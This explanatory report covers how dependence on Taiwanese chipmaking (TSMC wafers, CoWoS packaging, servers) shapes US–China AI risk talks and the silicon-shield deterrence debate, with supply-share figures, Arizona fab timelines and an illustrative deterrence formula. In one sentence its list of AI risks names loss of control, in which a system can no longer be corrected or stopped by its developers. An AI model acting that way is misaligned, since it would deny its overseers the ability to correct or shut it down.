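# How dependence on Taiwanese chipmaking ties US–China AI diplomacy to the Taiwan question

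## AI chips, Taiwan's status and the US–China talks on AI risk

Taiwan is a self-governing island of about 23 million people off the south-east coast of China. The People's Republic of China claims it as Chinese territory. The United States has no formal diplomatic relations with Taiwan but sells it weapons. Factories on the island make most of the processors that train and run advanced artificial intelligence. Washington and Beijing have begun to talk officially about the dangers of AI, first in 2024 and again in 2026. Very few firms can make AI chips, and a customer that loses one of these suppliers cannot quickly replace it. Whether the two governments can discuss AI risk without also bargaining over Taiwan depends first on these limits on supply, as does whether the chips make a war over the island more or less likely.

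### From design to server

An AI chip is a processor for training or running large AI models. The best known come from Nvidia, an American company that owns no chip factories. Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom do most of the design work, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026), and Broadcom designs some chips jointly with large data-centre operators such as Google. A modern chip holds billions of transistors, the tiny switches that do the computing, so engineers lay them out with specialised software, most of it from three suppliers.

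The finished design goes to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for other firms. The leading foundry is Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). Manufacturing starts with a wafer, a thin disc of very pure silicon, on which the circuits are built up in layers. A lithography machine projects a pattern onto the wafer with light, other machines etch the pattern or deposit new material, and the process repeats. Marciniak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, cites an OECD count of more than a thousand process steps and, for some chips, as many as 500 specialised chemicals. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that produce it. The industry labels each generation of the process in nanometres, with smaller numbers for newer generations.

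A wafer is cut into dies, small rectangles of working circuitry. A large model needs data to reach the processor die very fast, which requires high-bandwidth memory, a stack of memory dies placed close to the processor. The three firms that make it are SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States.

Advanced packaging then joins processor and memory into one working unit. In TSMC's version, the two sit side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) explains that older methods cannot fit enough connections into the space. Epoch AI also found that packaging was the main bottleneck in AI chip production from late 2024 to early 2025, and that memory became the main bottleneck once TSMC had added packaging capacity. Packaging supply has since tightened again. On TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing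 Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) in July, chief executive C.C. Wei told analysts that the shortage was limiting his customers' growth.

Foxconn, Quanta, Wistron and other contract manufacturers, many of them Taiwanese, mount the packaged chips on boards and build the boards into servers and racks. Cloud companies install the racks in data centres, where they provide compute, the processing power available for AI. Taiwan therefore has a role in making the wafers, packaging the chips and building the servers. Sherry Hsiao counts 150 suppliers in Taiwan for Nvidia's newest platform alone in *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan*, an article she wrote for the Council on Foreign Relations in September 2026.

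### Why a foundry is slow to replace

Wei said in April on TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that a new chip factory takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to reach full output. To change foundries, a customer has to learn the new supplier's process, run test chips through it, adapt the design and wait for capacity. Wei estimated in July that this takes about five years.

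Wei was speaking to investors, and it suits TSMC if investors believe that customers cannot leave. But the company's own timetable gives the claim some support. TSMC has made 3-nanometre chips in volume in Taiwan since late 2022. Construction of its 3-nanometre plant in Arizona is complete, but volume production there will not start until the second half of 2027, even though TSMC already knows the process. Part of the gap is deliberate, because TSMC starts each new generation in Taiwan to keep production close to its research staff. Money has not removed the delay either. TSMC now plans to invest a total of $265 billion in Arizona, but when analysts asked about the latest $100 billion, Wei would not give a firm schedule.

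Samsung also makes some chips for Nvidia, and Intel offers a rival form of packaging, which Wei said he welcomed because it would relieve pressure on TSMC's own lines. But *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a study of how governments might enforce AI agreements, finds no current alternative to TSMC's packaging at comparable scale or yield (the share of units that work).

A stage of production like this is a chokepoint, meaning that buyers depend on one or a few suppliers and cannot soon find others. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the danger at a chokepoint is losing the input, and that a higher price matters much less because the input is a small part of the final product's cost. This is less true of memory, which made up about two-thirds of the component cost of AI chips by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, so a jump in memory prices does hurt. Even so, the four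 largest American designers together spent $52 billion on components that year, while NVIDIA's *2026 Annual Report* (2026) gives revenue of $215.9 billion for NVIDIA alone. Firms in that position could pay much more for wafers and packaging, but they could not ship a processor without them.

### Export controls

Chokepoints also let governments use export controls, which are rules that restrict the sale of chips, chipmaking machines or manufacturing services to named countries or firms. The seller usually has to apply for a licence, which the government can grant, refuse or attach conditions to. The United States applies its rules to many foreign companies because their products depend on American technology, so a decision in Washington can bind a foundry in Taiwan or a memory maker in South Korea. The effect can be abrupt. According to Epoch AI, Samsung shipped an estimated 7 million stacks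 of high-bandwidth memory to Chinese customers in December 2024 alone, before a new round of American controls all but closed that market. Over a longer period, the target adapts. Marciniak expects stockpiling, substitution and state funding for a parallel industry, so a control that is effective today may be less so in ten years. Governments can also offer licences in negotiations, which is one reason chips keep coming up in diplomacy that is nominally about something else.

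### The Taiwan question

In 1949 the Chinese Communist Party won the civil war on the mainland, and the government of the Republic of China withdrew to Taiwan. The Communist Party has never ruled the island, but it holds that Taiwan is part of China and must be unified with the mainland. The Taiwan question is the dispute over that claim and over what the United States may do for the island.

Templeman argues in *Thinking through America's baseline priorities on Taiwan*, an essay for the Brookings Institution, that Beijing sees Taiwan's status as a matter of sovereignty and of the party's own right to rule. In this view, China's leaders can live with Taiwan's present autonomy, as they have for decades, but would go to war over formal independence. But China's Anti-Secession Law of 2005 provides for "non-peaceful means" not only if Taiwan secedes but also if Beijing decides that the possibilities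 for peaceful unification are exhausted.

Specialists disagree about how soon China's leader, Xi Jinping, wants to take control of Taiwan. Hsiao writes in the Council on Foreign Relations article that Xi has tied his personal legacy to bringing Taiwan under party rule in his lifetime. Templeman thinks the evidence that Xi is impatient is weak, and notes that Chinese military activity near the island increased after Tsai Ing-wen, of the more independence-minded party, became Taiwan's president in 2016. Xi had led the party for more than three years by then, so the timing suggests a reaction to events in Taiwan, though it doesn't rule out a private deadline. Neither writer thinks Beijing wants Taiwan mainly for its chips.

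American policy on Taiwan rests on a few texts from around 1979, when Washington moved its recognition from Taipei to Beijing. Under its "one China" policy, the United States recognises the People's Republic as the sole legal government of China. It "acknowledges" the Chinese position that Taiwan is part of China but does not endorse it. The Taiwan Relations Act, which Congress passed in 1979, commits the United States to make defensive arms available to Taiwan and to maintain its own capacity to resist force or coercion against the island, but does not oblige a president to fight.

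Beijing has objected to US arms sales to Taiwan ever since. In 1982 the Reagan administration told China that it intended to reduce them gradually, but assured Taiwan that it had set no end date and had not agreed to consult Beijing about them. An American president who offered to hold back weapons in return for Chinese promises on AI would go against that assurance.

Washington is deliberately vague about whether it would defend Taiwan. Templeman explains the vagueness as a bargaining position. Beijing would read a firm pledge as permanently ruling out unification, and might then launch the attack the pledge was meant to prevent. A firm refusal would break morale in Taiwan and invite pressure for a political takeover. China has its own reasons to stay vague about when it would use force. Each government therefore studies the other's wording closely, and a changed phrase in a summit statement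 can count as a concession.

American support for Taiwan dates from June 1950, when the United States intervened to prevent an invasion, long before the island had a chip industry. Presidents have justified that support by citing Taiwan's position between Japan and the Philippines, American credibility, later Taiwan's democracy and, most recently, its chips. The silicon shield is the claim that the world's need for Taiwanese chips helps protect Taiwan from attack.

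### What AI risk talks are for

AI risk talks are talks between the US and Chinese governments on the dangers of advanced AI, which fall roughly into four groups. The first is accidents, in which an AI system in a military or power network malfunctions and the other country mistakes the result for an attack. A direct line that officials use regularly would help in such cases. The second is misuse, in which someone, perhaps a criminal group hostile to both states, uses a model to mount cyberattacks or develop a biological weapon. The two governments could exchange warnings or agree on minimum safeguards for powerful models. The third is loss of control, in which even the developers can no longer correct or stop a system. Such a system could cause harm across borders, so each country has an interest in the other's precautions. The fourth is military use, where the talks concern limits on what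 armed forces delegate to AI. In an early example, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

Governments also have less cooperative reasons to attend the talks. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that former American officials believe the talks give Washington valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials can presumably learn about the United States the same way. Willingness to meet is therefore weak evidence that either government shares the other's fears.

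In trade talks on chips, each government holds something the other wants, such as an export licence or market access, and gives it up in exchange for something else. A warning about a malfunctioning AI system, by contrast, is easy to send, may spare both countries a crisis and does not require any chips to change hands. In practice, the two kinds of talks overlapped in 2026. Li (2026), in *US-China AI rivalry, part 1*, listed the subjects expected at the September dialogue as frontier models (the most capable ones), open-source risks and the theft of intellectual property, which is largely a commercial complaint. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the dialogue as part of consultations on economic and trade issues. Stan (2026), in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, discussed the talks on guardrails alongside chip sales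 to China that the United States had licensed but that were still stalled.

Press reports like these show that the subjects came up around the same time, but they do not establish issue linkage, in which one side asks for concessions on one subject in exchange for progress on another.

### Two rival answers

On one view, chip dependence makes AI talks inseparable from Taiwan policy. Computing power largely determines who leads in AI, and many of the chips that provide it are made in Taiwan, so a serious agreement to limit AI would eventually have to address the factories there. Beijing already puts Taiwan first in its relations with Washington. Hsiao notes in the Council on Foreign Relations article that Chinese state media quoted Xi, during the May 2026 summit, calling Taiwan the most important issue between the two countries. She expects American policymakers to find it increasingly hard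 to keep AI competition and Taiwan apart.

The other view is that dependence gives both governments more reason to talk, because a war would cut off chips that neither could quickly replace. Hsiao's article also supports this view, urging Washington to use its dependence to argue, at home and with Beijing, for stability in the Taiwan Strait. But she reports that Chinese regulators are considering a ban on Chinese companies using foreign foundries, including TSMC, for their advanced chips. The less China's AI industry needs Taiwan, the weaker this reason for Beijing to talk, and the more the argument depends on American fears.

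If the first view is right, an arms sale or a dispute over wording on Taiwan is likely to delay the AI talks, and Chinese negotiators are likely to ask for concessions on Taiwan in return for commitments on AI. If the second is right, the talks are likely to survive such disputes, and officials in both countries are likely to cite the chip supply as a reason to continue them.

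## How much of the AI chip supply comes from Taiwan

The usual figure for Taiwan's share of the world's advanced chips, "over 90%", is for 2019 and does not measure AI chips. Newer data also show heavy dependence on Taiwan, to different degrees for wafers, packaging and servers.

### Where "over 90%" comes from

BCG and SIA (2021) breaks down the world's 2019 wafer capacity by region and type of chip. It is a joint study by the Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade body. Taiwan had 92% of the capacity for logic chips on processes finer than 10 nanometres, and South Korea had the other 8%. Logic chips compute rather than store data, so this category includes phone and laptop processors as well as AI chips. It made up only about 2% of all wafer capacity at the time. Taiwan had 20% of capacity across all types of chip. The trade body also had a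 policy aim, and in a short summary of the study, BCG and SIA called for a $50 billion federal programme to support chipmaking in the United States.

The same two organisations repeated the count for 2022 in *Emerging Resilience in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Varadarajan, Koch-Weser and colleagues, 2024), which put Taiwan at 69%, South Korea at 31% and the United States at zero. Some of the change is probably new Samsung capacity, and some may come from the two studies including different factories. The shares also depend on the cut-off. Tom's Hardware points out that Intel had no process below 10 nanometres on this count because "Intel 7" still belonged to the 10-nanometre class. With the cut-off at 16 nanometres, Taiwan's share was 61%, according to a World Trade Organization report that Opportimes' *Global semiconductor revenue* (2023) summarises.

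Later writers repeated the 2019 figure but changed what it measured. Liu's *Beyond the Silicon Shield* cites a 2023 estimate from the US International Trade Commission that Taiwan produces around 92% of logic chips below 10 nanometres, although the 2019 figure was a share of capacity, not output. The Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* (2026) gives "about 90%" as Taiwan's current share of the advanced logic chips that AI needs. Liu also cites American agencies' estimate that Taiwan supplies over 90% of US imports of advanced logic chips, which is a separate statistic with a coincidentally similar value.

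According to TSMC's accounts, 74% of its wafer revenue in 2025 came from 7-nanometre and finer processes. This figure describes the company's own mix of sales, but it can be mistaken for TSMC's share of the world's advanced chip production, which also depends on how much its rivals make.

### TSMC's share of AI chips

TSMC had 69.9% of world foundry revenue in 2025, up from 64.4% a year earlier, according to data from the research firm TrendForce reported in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC rides AI wave to net nearly 70% of global foundry market* (2026). Its share reached a record 72.5% in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan. These percentages cover chips of every kind and include TSMC's factories outside Taiwan. Because they measure revenue, TSMC's high prices make its share larger than it would be in a count of wafers.

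Designers who rely mainly on TSMC accounted for about 94% of AI chips in 2025, based on Epoch AI's figures. The large exception is Huawei, whose Ascend chips come from a separate Chinese supply chain and made up roughly 6%. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* counts only TSMC wafers for Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD. Among the main chips of 2025, Epoch AI lists Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell generations on TSMC's 4N and 4NP processes, Google's TPU v6 and Amazon's Trainium2 on 5 nanometres, and AMD's MI350 and Google's TPU v7 on 3 nanometres.

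The 94% figure is an upper limit on Taiwan's share, because Samsung makes some AI chips and Nvidia already gets some from TSMC's plant in Arizona, as t.media reports. TSMC does not publish each site's output by customer, so nobody outside the companies can say how far below 94% Taiwan's share is.

Less of the supply of the newest chips comes from outside Taiwan. Nvidia's Rubin, Amazon's Trainium3, AMD's MI350X and Google's latest TPUs are all moving to TSMC's 3-nanometre process in 2026, according to an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis, described in The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines*. The working plant in Arizona runs a 4-nanometre process, so it can make Blackwell dies but not Rubin dies, and Arizona's 3-nanometre plant is not yet in production. The shift to a new generation has therefore made American AI companies more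 dependent on Taiwan for wafers in 2026, even as construction in Arizona speeds up.

SemiAnalysis also expects AI chips to take 86% of TSMC's 3-nanometre capacity by 2027. When phone chips used most of a production line, TSMC could ease a shortage of AI chips by shifting wafers from phone chips to AI chips. If the forecast is right, it will have much less phone capacity to shift.

### Packaging and servers

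Packaging is probably even more concentrated than wafer production. TSMC's main form of advanced packaging is its own design, called CoWoS ("chip on wafer on substrate"). Semiconductor Engineering reports a Morgan Stanley estimate that TSMC would have 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity in 2026, with the rest at the American company Amkor and the Taiwanese companies UMC and ASE. The estimate somewhat overstates TSMC's position because it excludes rival methods from Intel and Samsung, but a chip designed for CoWoS cannot simply switch to one of those.

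Epoch AI found that the four big designers also used a much larger share of the world's CoWoS packaging and memory supply in 2025 than of its 3-to-5-nanometre wafers. AI companies could in principle outbid phone makers for wafers, but phone makers had no comparable CoWoS capacity to bid for.

TSMC is adding a great deal of packaging capacity in Taiwan. Qin and Yang (2026), in *TSMC Expands Advanced Packaging Capacity in Southern Taiwan*, report that the city of Taibao is becoming one of the largest advanced packaging bases in the world. Conventional packaging, which most ordinary chips use, is more spread out geographically. Varadarajan and colleagues put mainland China's share of all packaging and testing capacity in 2022 at 30% and Taiwan's at 28%.

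No good market-share figures exist for servers, only lists of suppliers. The best-known example is the list of 150 Taiwanese partners behind Nvidia's newest platform, Vera Rubin. AMD's competing system, Helios, relies on the packaging companies ASE and Siliconware and the server makers Wiwynn, Wistron and Inventec, according to the Council on Foreign Relations article. OpenAI designed its first chip, Jalapeño, with Broadcom, and TSMC manufactures it. Designing its own chip can therefore make an AI company less dependent on Nvidia without making it less dependent on Taiwan.

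A list of suppliers is weak evidence about a chokepoint because it gives the same weight to a company that makes a bracket as to one that makes the processor. It also counts companies rather than where they manufacture, and Taiwanese companies have factories abroad. ASE, for example, has packaging plants in Malaysia and mainland China. Server assembly is probably the easiest of these stages to move because it does not depend on a process that only one company has mastered.

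### TSMC's plants in Arizona

The main American effort to reduce the dependence is reshoring, or moving chip production from Taiwan to the customer's country. Most of it is happening at TSMC's site in Phoenix. The dates below come mainly from GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026), which draws on TSMC's statements, and Chen's *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (2026). A fab is a wafer factory, and A16 is TSMC's name for a chipmaking generation that follows 2 nanometres.

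| Plant | Process | Progress | Volume production |
|---|---|---|---|
| First fab | 4 nm | Operating | Since late 2024 |
| Second fab | 3 nm | Building complete, equipment due from late 2026 | Second half of 2027 |
| Third fab | 2 nm and A16 | Equipment due from September 2027 | By the end of the decade |
| Fourth fab | 2 nm or finer | Early construction | No date |
| Fifth fab | 2 nm or finer | Groundbreaking on 4 December 2026 | No date |
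| First packaging plant | CoWoS and 3D stacking | Early construction | First output before 2029 |

Output figures for TSMC's Arizona fabs are scarce. GeekRadar reports that, according to Apple, the first fab is making more than 100 million chips for Apple products in 2026, but those chips go into phones, tablets and watches, so the figure is little help in estimating AI chip output. TSMC promises "tens of thousands of semiconductor wafers per month" on its Arizona page but gives no date.

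About 30% of TSMC's capacity at 2 nanometres and finer will be in Arizona once all its announced fabs there are complete, according to the City of Phoenix. Nearly all the rest would be in Taiwan. Because TSMC starts each generation in Taiwan, the newest process would probably still be available only there for some years, as has been the case with 3 nanometres. TSMC's A14 generation is due in volume in 2028. AMD has said it will use A14 in Arizona, but TSMC has set no date for it there.

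Until new packaging lines open in Arizona, most AI dies made there have to go to Taiwan for packaging before anyone can use them, so a stoppage on the island would hold up these chips too. Phoenix Business Journal's *TSMC breaks ground on advanced packaging facility in north Phoenix* (2026) reports that TSMC confirmed in April that it had begun early construction. Kevin Zhang, a senior TSMC executive, told reporters that the company aimed for first production before 2029 and was working with Amkor to speed this up. These reports are hard to reconcile with Semiconductor Engineering's remark that TSMC already has "major" packaging capacity in the United States.

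### The investment pledges

TSMC's planned US investment grew from $12 billion in 2020 to $65 billion by April 2024, $165 billion in March 2025 and $265 billion in July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion U.S. Chip Expansion* (2026). At the December groundbreaking, C.C. Wei spoke of an additional $100 billion and President Trump put the total at $365 billion. TSMC then clarified that Wei had meant the $100 billion announced in July and that the official figure was still $265 billion, according to Reuters' *TSMC says it has not increased investment in Arizona factory* (2026).

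Sources also differ on the number of plants. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026) gives 12 facilities. The Arizona Commerce Authority's *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion Investment In Arizona* (2026) lists ten fabs, two packaging plants and a research centre, which is also 12 without the research centre.

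These totals don't show when the factories will start running. TSMC expects to invest $60–64 billion worldwide in 2026. At that rate, $265 billion is more than four years of its entire capital budget, and the company is also building in Taiwan. Construction under the earlier $165 billion plan was already due to continue beyond 2030.

American production is also expensive. BCG and SIA estimated in 2021 that building a fab in the United States and running it for ten years cost 25–50% more than in Asia, and attributed 40–70% of the gap to government incentives. The US government has since introduced large subsidies, but TSMC still expects its overseas plants to reduce its gross margin by 3% to 4% over the next few years.

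Under the January 2026 trade agreement between the United States and Taiwan, Taiwanese companies committed to invest $250 billion in American semiconductor and AI industries, and Taiwan's government agreed to provide them with $250 billion in credit, according to the Stimson Center. The Commerce Department instead describes the second $250 billion as "additional Taiwan investment". If the Stimson description is right, the headline total of $500 billion counts some factories twice, once as an investment and once as the loan that pays for it. The total probably also overlaps with TSMC's pledge, because the department presents the July increase as a result of the agreement. Taiwanese companies have a strong reason to take part, since they can avoid certain American tariffs only by investing enough in US production.

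Sources also differ on the Trump administration's target. *All-In on AI* describes it as meeting 40% of American demand for advanced chips from domestic plants by the end of Trump's term. In another essay, the Stimson Center describes a demand to move 40% of chip manufacturing to the United States by 2028. Taiwan's government said that moving 40% of capacity was "impossible". Because American demand accounts for only part of what Taiwan produces, the United States could meet 40% of its own demand long before it had taken over 40% of Taiwan's industry. Trump has gone further and said he expects the United States to have half of the chip manufacturing business by 2029.

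### Samsung and Intel

In 2021, BCG and SIA listed only Samsung and Intel, besides TSMC, as able to make logic chips at 10 nanometres or below. Samsung is the larger foundry, but its foundry revenue in 2025 was $12.63 billion, about a tenth of TSMC's. In late 2024, Intel's foundry business was still so small that the research firm Counterpoint put it under "other".

Samsung is a smaller backup for Taiwanese production than South Korea's 31% share of advanced capacity in 2022 would suggest. Samsung uses some of that capacity for its own processors, and an AI company would need years to adapt its designs to use the rest. Samsung has also been building plants in Texas, and Intel in Arizona and Ohio. For now, these plants matter most to customers starting a new design, who can still choose a foundry.

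### When the United States could manage without Taiwan

BCG and SIA estimated that if the world permanently lost Taiwan's foundries, replacing them would take at least three years and $350 billion. The cost estimate is now much too low, because it dates from when Taiwanese foundries together earned $42 billion a year, and TSMC alone earned almost three times that in 2025. The three-year minimum is for an unprecedented effort, in which projects around the world would compete for the same machines and engineers.

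Varadarajan and colleagues forecast that, under more normal conditions, the United States would have 28% of capacity below 10 nanometres by 2032, against 47% for Taiwan and 9% for South Korea. They based this on the plants that companies had announced by early 2024. Since then, TSMC has quadrupled its American commitment, and Intel has cancelled the German factory that made up part of Europe's expected share. The researchers also expected "leading-edge" to mean finer than 3 nanometres by 2030, so the American share of capacity for the chips AI companies want to buy could be much smaller than 28%.

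Tom's Hardware reports that Taiwan's Industrial Technology Research Institute expects TSMC to keep its lead until at least 2032. According to the second Stimson essay, the United States could match Taiwan's cluster of suppliers and skilled workers, but this "will likely take decades". Hsiao, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, points to shortages of labour and water, and doubts that the new plants will make a meaningful difference before the AI competition with China reaches a decisive stage.

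If TSMC keeps to its schedule, some AI chips could be both fabricated and packaged in Arizona by about 2029. That would be valuable to a government that needs a limited number of secure chips, but it would fall far short of supplying the American AI industry, whose demand is growing faster than the plants' output. Meeting most of that demand without Taiwan before the mid-2030s looks unlikely on present evidence, and would require TSMC to build abroad much faster than it has so far.

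Even with a complete Arizona site, the United States would still depend on other countries for memory and minerals. In 2022 it had 3% of the world's capacity for DRAM, the type of memory in AI chips, and Varadarajan and colleagues expect it to have only 9% by 2032. Chinese companies supply almost all of the world's gallium and germanium, two minerals that chipmakers need. The Stimson Center notes that Chinese exports of germanium to Taiwan fell to zero between 2022 and 2024. An American factory could face the same problem.

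### China's dependence

China depends on Taiwan through a different set of purchases, for which the figures are much less reliable. Chinese companies can legally buy some American AI chips when the United States grants a licence. The Nvidia models at the centre of the licensing disputes, the H20 and the H200, belong to the Hopper generation, so TSMC makes their wafers. Licensed sales of these chips therefore depend on production in Taiwan. The volume is uncertain and seems to have been small lately, because sales that the United States had licensed were still stalled in 2026.

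Import figures would understate China's dependence on Taiwanese chipmaking because they omit smuggled Nvidia chips and chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres, both of which are made from TSMC wafers. Some Chinese companies may also want TSMC to make chips they have designed, within the limits of American rules. Chinese regulators are considering a ban on foreign foundries that would cover Huawei, Alibaba and ByteDance. The ban would have little point if none of these companies had any prospect of ordering abroad.

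China's main alternative is Huawei, whose chips come from Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), the largest Chinese foundry. SMIC lacks ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines, so it produces fine patterns more slowly and with more faulty dies. Huawei accounted for 6% of the world's AI chips in 2025, but that figure doesn't show how much of China's own demand Huawei met, and it excludes other Chinese designers. Huawei was also a TSMC customer before American controls restricted its access, so if it stockpiled TSMC dies, its production would look more independent of Taiwan than it was. SMIC does not publish its output of AI dies, and outside analysts have to guess how many of them work.

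Forecasts from before the present build-up are a poor guide to China's chipmaking capacity. Varadarajan and colleagues found almost no capacity below 10 nanometres in mainland China in 2022. They expected its share of the world total to reach no more than 3% by 2032, and its share of capacity from 10 to 22 nanometres to triple to 19%. Huawei's output in 2025 shows that China has since added some capacity below 10 nanometres, but not how much.

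If Taiwan's factories stopped, the US companies Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD would lose most of their supply of new AI chips, and Chinese companies would lose whatever they still get from those designers. China's SMIC could continue to supply Huawei, but in volumes that were small by world standards in 2025. Beijing is trying to increase them.

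## How chip dependence could deter an attack on Taiwan

The idea that chips protect Taiwan is older than today's AI industry. In *A 'Silicon Shield' Protects Taiwan From China*, the journalist Craig Addison (2000) pointed out that the island had become the third-largest producer of information technology hardware, after the United States and Japan. An attack on Taiwanese manufacturers such as Acer, Quanta and TSMC would also hurt the American companies that bought from them, including IBM, Dell and Cisco. Addison thought Chinese officers might miss this but President Jiang Zemin would not. Jiang was an engineer who had been minister of electronics in the 1980s, and his son was a partner in a chip factory project in Shanghai.

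Addison argued mainly about what the United States would do. He compared Taiwan with Kuwait, which an American-led coalition had freed from Iraqi occupation in 1991, in his view mainly to protect the supply of oil. He first called American action to defend Taiwan "highly probable", then "certain" in a longer version for the Taipei Times (2001) in May 2001, a month after President George W. Bush said the US military would protect Taiwan. Addison also explained how companies might pressure the president. Dell had bought $4.5 billion worth of computer parts from Taiwan in 2000, and its founder was a friend and supporter of Bush. A book followed later in 2001 and a documentary in 2009, as Hsieh (2019) recounts.

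The war over Kuwait is a poor guide to a war with China. Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and most of Kuwait's oil was still in the ground when the fighting ended. A war over Taiwan could stop chip production for years even if the United States won, so it would be a bad way to protect the supply. Addison's other precedent is also doubtful. In 1996 China fired missiles into the Taiwan Strait, and President Clinton sent two aircraft carrier groups. Addison took this as a warning not to disrupt Taiwan's exports, as well as a defence of its first free presidential election. But the United States had already protected Taiwan in 1950, before it made chips, so chips are not needed to explain Clinton's response.

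The online magazine Domino Theory distinguishes two routes to deterrence in Addison's argument. China might hold back because it fears losing its own supply of chips, or because it expects the United States and others to fight to protect theirs.

Taiwanese experts whom Domino Theory interviewed mostly think the first route is out of date. Jason Hsu, a former Taiwanese legislator, said it made more sense in 2000, when China needed Taiwan's help to build a technology sector and TSMC was eager to expand on the mainland. Since then, American export controls have cut China off from many of TSMC's advanced chips, and Beijing has made self-sufficiency its priority. "Out of date" may be too strong, because Taiwan still supplied about 36% of China's imported chips when the article appeared, and losing them would hurt Chinese factories. But the first route is weak for AI chips, because American companies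 buy most of those that TSMC makes. The AI boom has therefore increased what the United States could lose in Taiwan far more than what China could lose.

When he was TSMC's chairman, Mark Liu said that chips would neither cause a Chinese invasion of Taiwan nor prevent one. He said China "will not not invade Taiwan because of semiconductors." TSMC had commercial reasons to stay out of the argument, but many specialists on Taiwan agree with him.

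### An illustrative calculation

A simple formula shows how the two routes fit together. Suppose that China attacks if

pV − C − c − qL > 0

Here p is the chance that the attack succeeds and V is the value to Beijing of taking Taiwan. C is the general cost of the war, and c is the cost to China of losing its own chip supply. The chance that the United States intervenes is q, and L is the loss China would suffer if it did. The first route works through c and the second through q.

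These numbers are invented, and only their relative size matters. Let p be 0.6, V 100, C 30 and L 60. If c is 20 and q is 0.5, the expected gain is 60, the losses are 30, 20 and 30, and the result is −20, so China does not attack. The table shows how the result changes with c and q. The last column gives the value of V at which China would be indifferent between attacking and not.

| Situation | c | q | Result | Break-even V |
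|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20 | 0.5 | −20 | 133 |
| Export controls reduce China's chip supply | 5 | 0.5 | −5 | 108 |
| Export controls, then reshoring to the United States | 5 | 0.3 | +7 | 88 |
| Export controls, then greater American dependence on AI chips | 5 | 0.8 | −23 | 138 |

Export controls reduce the number of chips China would lose by attacking, and reshoring gives the United States less reason to fight. In this example, an attack becomes worthwhile for China only when both happen. If American dependence on AI chips instead raises the chance of US intervention to 0.8, deterrence is slightly stronger than it was at the start, even though China would lose few chips.

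Given these break-even values, chips affect the decision only if the Chinese government values Taiwan at between about 88 and 138. A government that valued it at 80 would hold back in all four situations, and one that valued it at 150 would attack in all four. Nobody outside the Chinese leadership knows the real value, or whether it stays the same from year to year. A declaration of independence by Taiwan, for example, could raise it suddenly.

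The formula also treats p as fixed, which understates the second route because American intervention would make a Chinese victory less likely. But McCallion (2022), in *Semiconductors Are Not a Reason to Defend Taiwan*, suggests that faith in the silicon shield has probably contributed to Taiwan's low defence spending, which would have raised p.

### Why expectations matter

The political scientist Dale Copeland argues that leaders deciding on war consider the trade they expect in future, and that present trade can be misleading. According to his trade-expectations theory, which *The Chain of Peace* (Pham and Scholten, 2026) summarises, a country that depends heavily on trade has good reason to keep the peace as long as its leaders expect secure access to markets and resources. If they expect to lose that access, the same dependence becomes a reason for war, because peace is worth less to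 them and conquest may look like a way to get what they need.

Japan in 1941 is the usual example. It depended on American oil, and when the United States cut off the supply, Japan went to war partly to seize the oil fields of what is now Indonesia. The theory helps explain why people could reasonably disagree for so long about whether trade prevents wars, because the same volume of trade can have opposite effects depending on what leaders expect to happen to it.

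In the formula, c should therefore be the value of the chips that China expects to receive in the coming years if it does not attack. If Beijing expects Washington to cut it off soon whatever China does, c is already small, and the chip trade does very little to deter an attack even while shipments continue. Pham and Scholten note that the Trump administration lifted restrictions on chip design software in July 2025 and eased the licensing of Nvidia's H200 in January 2026. Both decisions increased what China could buy, but Chinese officials have also seen how quickly such decisions can change, so recent American policy gives them little to rely on.

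Finding examples that fit Copeland's theory is easier than testing it. Leaders seldom record what they expect from trade ten years ahead, and a historian who knows that a war followed can usually find some earlier pessimism about trade.

The statistical evidence on trade and war is also mixed. *Networks of Military Alliances, Wars, and International Trade* (2014) reviews several studies. Barbieri found that from 1870 to 1938, low or moderate interdependence could be associated with fewer conflicts, but high interdependence with more. Martin, Mayer and Thoenig found that between 1950 and 2000, two countries were less likely to have a military dispute if they traded more with each other, and more likely if one of them traded more with other countries. A plausible reason is that a country with many other partners loses less by fighting one of them. By the same logic, China would have less to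 fear from losing Taiwan's chips once it could get chips elsewhere. But these are correlations, and countries that expect to fight may reduce trade beforehand.

### The suppliers behind TSMC

Pham and Scholten think older research focused too much on the volume of trade and too little on which goods countries trade. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, it found other buyers for its energy, and the disruption was manageable. A country that loses its only source of an essential machine cannot turn to another supplier. The effect of trade on peace should therefore be strongest at chokepoints.

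Their study, *Complex global value chains and economic interdependence* (2026), tests a broader version of this claim. In a global value chain, companies in several countries supply inputs for the same product. An earlier conference paper with the same title (2023) proposed measuring the foreign inputs in a country's traded goods. The 2026 study covers all international crises and examines which escalated. It uses qualitative comparative analysis, which compares cases to find combinations of conditions that regularly accompany an outcome. The study concludes that global value chains generally promote peace and that reshoring can unintentionally undermine it. A case study of chips and relations between Taipei, Beijing and Washington illustrates how this might work.

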